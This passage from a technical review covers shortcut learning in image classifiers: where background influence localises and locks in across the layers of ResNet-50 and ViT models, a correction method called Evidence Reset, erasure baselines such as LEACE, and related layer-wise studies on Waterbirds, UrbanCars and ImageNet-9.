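| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6 | 86.2 | 66 | 6.1 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9 | 89.4 | 62 | 7.0 |

In 80 to 89% of the pairs that showed both changes, the background's trace spread beyond its original position before local replacement stopped working. The order was the same in 77 to 82% of pairs on two other datasets, ImageNet-9 and a set of images of dogs in different environments.

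Wang and Lu use "lock-in" to mean only that a change at the background's original position can no longer undo its influence. The influence has moved to other positions, such as those of the bird. It is still reversible, because copying the whole state from the reference run, at any layer, would always reproduce the reference answer.

Some lock-in also follows from the transformer's design. A standard ViT-B/16 classifies from the class token alone, which this method never swaps, so replacing patch vectors after the last layer cannot change the answer. For this network, the layer at which lock-in occurs is therefore more informative than whether it occurs.

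ResNet-50 has no class token and averages all positions before its linear last layer, so withdrawability at the final grid is the share of the score change that comes from the background's positions. If that share is still below 0.2, more than 80% of the background's effect on the score comes through the bird's positions. That would fit with the scene information that Achara and colleagues decoded from the bird's pixels.

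The loss of locality is harder to explain. If the background fills 80% of the grid and its trace spreads evenly across it, locality falls only to about 0.8. For locality to halve in a ResNet-50, the average difference at a bird position would have to be about four times the average at a background position. That would be a surprisingly strong effect of the scene on the bird's representation, so the result is worth checking independently.

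### Correcting the influence early or late

Wang and Lu turned these measurements into a correction called Evidence Reset. A small added network reconstructs what the states at the background's positions would have been in the reference run, using only the states around them. Another small network chooses the layer for each image. Training steers it toward layers with a high value of (1 − L)W, where the trace has begun to spread but local replacement still works. The original classifier's weights do not change. Evidence Reset needs the background mask to classify a new image, but not the reference picture.

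To test whether lock-in marks a real boundary, the researchers applied the correction at every layer. The best correction before lock-in gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one after it, and the best layer came before lock-in for 83 to 91% of the images.

Two features of the test favour layers before lock-in. Wang and Lu used the correct label to choose the best layer for each image. Lock-in occurs at around 60% of the network's depth, so there are usually more layers to choose from before it than after it. The reconstruction network was also trained only at layers before each training image's lock-in, so it had less training on deep layers. Results for individual layers avoid the first problem. The corrected classifier was right for 94.1% of images one layer before lock-in, 89.2% one layer after it, and 87.1% three or more layers after it. The decline is real,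 but may partly reflect the reconstruction network's limited training on deep layers.

The full method performed well on Waterbirds. These are the worst-group accuracies (in %):

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Refitted last layer | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Correction at one fixed layer | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.1 | 94.5 |

Correcting the background's states at any reasonable depth accounts for most of the gain over standard training. Choosing the layer separately for each image adds about 2.4 points. The comparison with refitting is also uneven because Evidence Reset receives a mask that separates the bird from the scene.

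On ImageNet-9, Evidence Reset reduced the background gap from 14.1 points to 7.7 for ResNet-50 and from 13.1 to 7.0 for the transformer. On UrbanCars, correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, averaged over the two networks. Correcting the second object as well raised it to 80.1%. When Wang and Lu corrected one shortcut, the networks' dependence on the other rose slightly.

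### Does influence remain after erasure?

Wang and Lu also compared erasure with replacement on the same classifiers. They fitted the erasers to balanced groups so that they would not remove information about the bird or car along with the shortcut. They then fitted a new linear probe for the shortcut to the representation just before the last layer. The "residual" in the table is the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction for the reference picture, divided by the same distance without correction. It is 1 if the intervention has no effect and 0 if the two predictions match. All figures are averages over both datasets and both networks.

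| Intervention | Probe accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 61.8 | 1.00 |
| Set the shortcut's states to zero | 75.8 | 78.8 | 0.47 |
| Iterative null-space projection | 51.8 | 81.8 | 0.31 |
| LEACE at the shortcut's positions | 50.9 | 82.6 | 0.28 |
| LEACE at all positions | 50.4 | 82.1 | 0.27 |
| Replacement at one fixed layer | 55.2 | 84.2 | 0.19 |
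| Evidence Reset | 53.7 | 85.6 | 0.16 |

After LEACE, the probe does no better than chance, yet the predictions still differ from those for the reference pictures. Wang and Lu conclude that the shortcut can still influence predictions even when a linear probe can no longer detect it, perhaps in a nonlinear form or through states it has already altered.

This is possible, but for backgrounds the residual is a poor measure of it. The reference picture contains the opposite background, whereas LEACE moves every image to the average scene. In the two-entry example, that average lies halfway between forest and lake. Suppose "waterbird" scores 5 over a lake and 1 over a forest. For a lake image, a perfect eraser might give a score of 3, which differs from the reference score of 1 even though nothing of the lake remains. The distance that Wang and Lu use grows roughly with the square of the difference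 when differences are small, so stopping halfway would leave a residual of about 0.25, close to LEACE's 0.27 and 0.28. The argument does not apply to the second object in UrbanCars, which is absent from the reference picture.

Wang and Lu list a residual of 0.36 on Waterbirds for changing the background in the picture itself, which also does not fit the definition. This edit should produce the reference picture, so the residual should be zero. They may have used different replacement backgrounds, but the residuals are probably best read as a rough ranking.

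### Encoding without use

Another way to separate encoding from use is to compare networks trained with and without a shortcut. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) identified visual patterns that carried the shortcut in a network trained on biased data, then looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the bias. The second network also contained them, separable from other patterns and located in coherent regions of the image, so a network can encode a shortcut cue without having learned it as a shortcut. In the biased network, weakening the patterns changed how much its predictions relied on them. The patterns remained traceable through most layers and faded only in the last stage, where the network pools information from different positions.

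An experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* suggests that networks more often encode a feature without using it when the feature is easy. Small networks trained on artificial binary data kept an easy feature fairly decodable even when it did not predict the label, but a difficult feature was reliably decodable only when the network used it. If scenes are easier to recognise than birds, finding the scene in a representation is weaker evidence that the classifier uses it than finding the bird would be.

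The mismatch also appears in Qwen3-VL-8B, a much larger model that processes images and text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a search for the direction in the model's representation with the strongest effect on its behaviour in two reasoning tasks. Intervening on any of 100 random directions had no comparable effect. But a probe restricted to the strongest direction identified which task the model was doing only 54% of the time, against an average of 82.5% for random directions. Ranking directions by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the one with the strongest effect. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that tests of decodability flag concepts merely correlated with the outcome.

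Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which layers are responsible for a shortcut by training different parts of a network on different images. They divided networks into six blocks, the last of which is the final linear layer. Some blocks learned from Waterbirds images with random backgrounds, while the others learned from images whose backgrounds almost always matched the bird. All blocks trained at the same time, and the test images had random backgrounds.

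The table gives the test errors when all blocks were trained on one kind of image. The last two columns give the share of the extra error removed by training only the last layer, or only the encoder below it, on random backgrounds instead. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Error, random backgrounds | Error, matching backgrounds | Extra error removed by last layer | Extra error removed by encoder |
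|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 19.9 | 69 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 67 | 99.6 |
| VGG-11 | 2.5 | 25.3 | 67 | 99 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8 | 10.9 | 80 | 99.8 |

Training the last layer on better data removed at least two thirds of the extra error, much as refitting does. The encoder's data mattered even more. A last layer trained on matching backgrounds made almost no additional errors when the encoder had been trained on random backgrounds. The two-cue calculation gives a similar result when the bird reading is accurate enough to outweigh the background.

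Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that early layers mostly encode the shortcut and later ones mostly "forget" the core features. The first claim is only loosely true of Waterbirds, since the block just before the last layer contributed most to encoding in ResNet-18, at 35%. The second is clearer, since the first four blocks together accounted for less than 10% of the forgetting in every network. Blocks trained on birds with matching backgrounds therefore still passed on most of what later blocks needed to recognise the birds.

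The layers affected also depend on the shortcut. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025), found that artificial patches affected deeper layers more when they appeared in every image of a class than in only some. Both studies compare networks trained on different data, so they describe how a shortcut forms, not which states a trained network uses for a particular photograph.

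### Mismatched states and imperfect masks

Swapping background states between photographs creates combinations of vectors that no single photograph would produce. The states at the bird's positions may already contain traces of the lake when the researcher replaces the states around them with ones from a forest. Later layers did not receive such combinations in training, so the classifier's answer may change because of the mismatch rather than the missing lake. Setting the states to zero makes this problem worse, which may be why it left the largest residual in the comparison of interventions.

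Wang and Lu tested for the problem by copying in states from a picture with a different background of the same kind, such as another lake. This swap creates a similar mismatch without changing the type of scene, and it did not reproduce the pattern of spreading followed by lock-in. They also swapped unrelated regions of the same size, but that control cannot work for most backgrounds, because a background that covers more than half the picture leaves no equally large region outside it. They excluded such pairs from the comparison.

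The choice of reference picture moderately affects the measured depth of lock-in. Across 2,312 images, the depths measured with a background of the opposite kind and with a randomly chosen background had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 11% of the network's depth. Enlarging the mask moved lock-in to deeper layers but did not eliminate it, so the exact depth depends partly on how the researcher draws the mask.

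Waterbirds includes exact outlines of the birds, which ordinary photographs lack. To test how precise the masks must be, Wang and Lu degraded them before applying Evidence Reset. Worst-group accuracy with intact masks was 85.4% in this test, well below the 93.1% and 94.5% in their main results on the same dataset, so the drops are more informative than the absolute accuracies. Enlarging the masks by 40% lowered accuracy to 80.9%, and cutting holes in 40% of their area lowered it to 70.7%. Holes leave parts of the original background in the representation, where they can still affect the answer, so it is safer for a mask to cover slightly too much than to miss some of the background.
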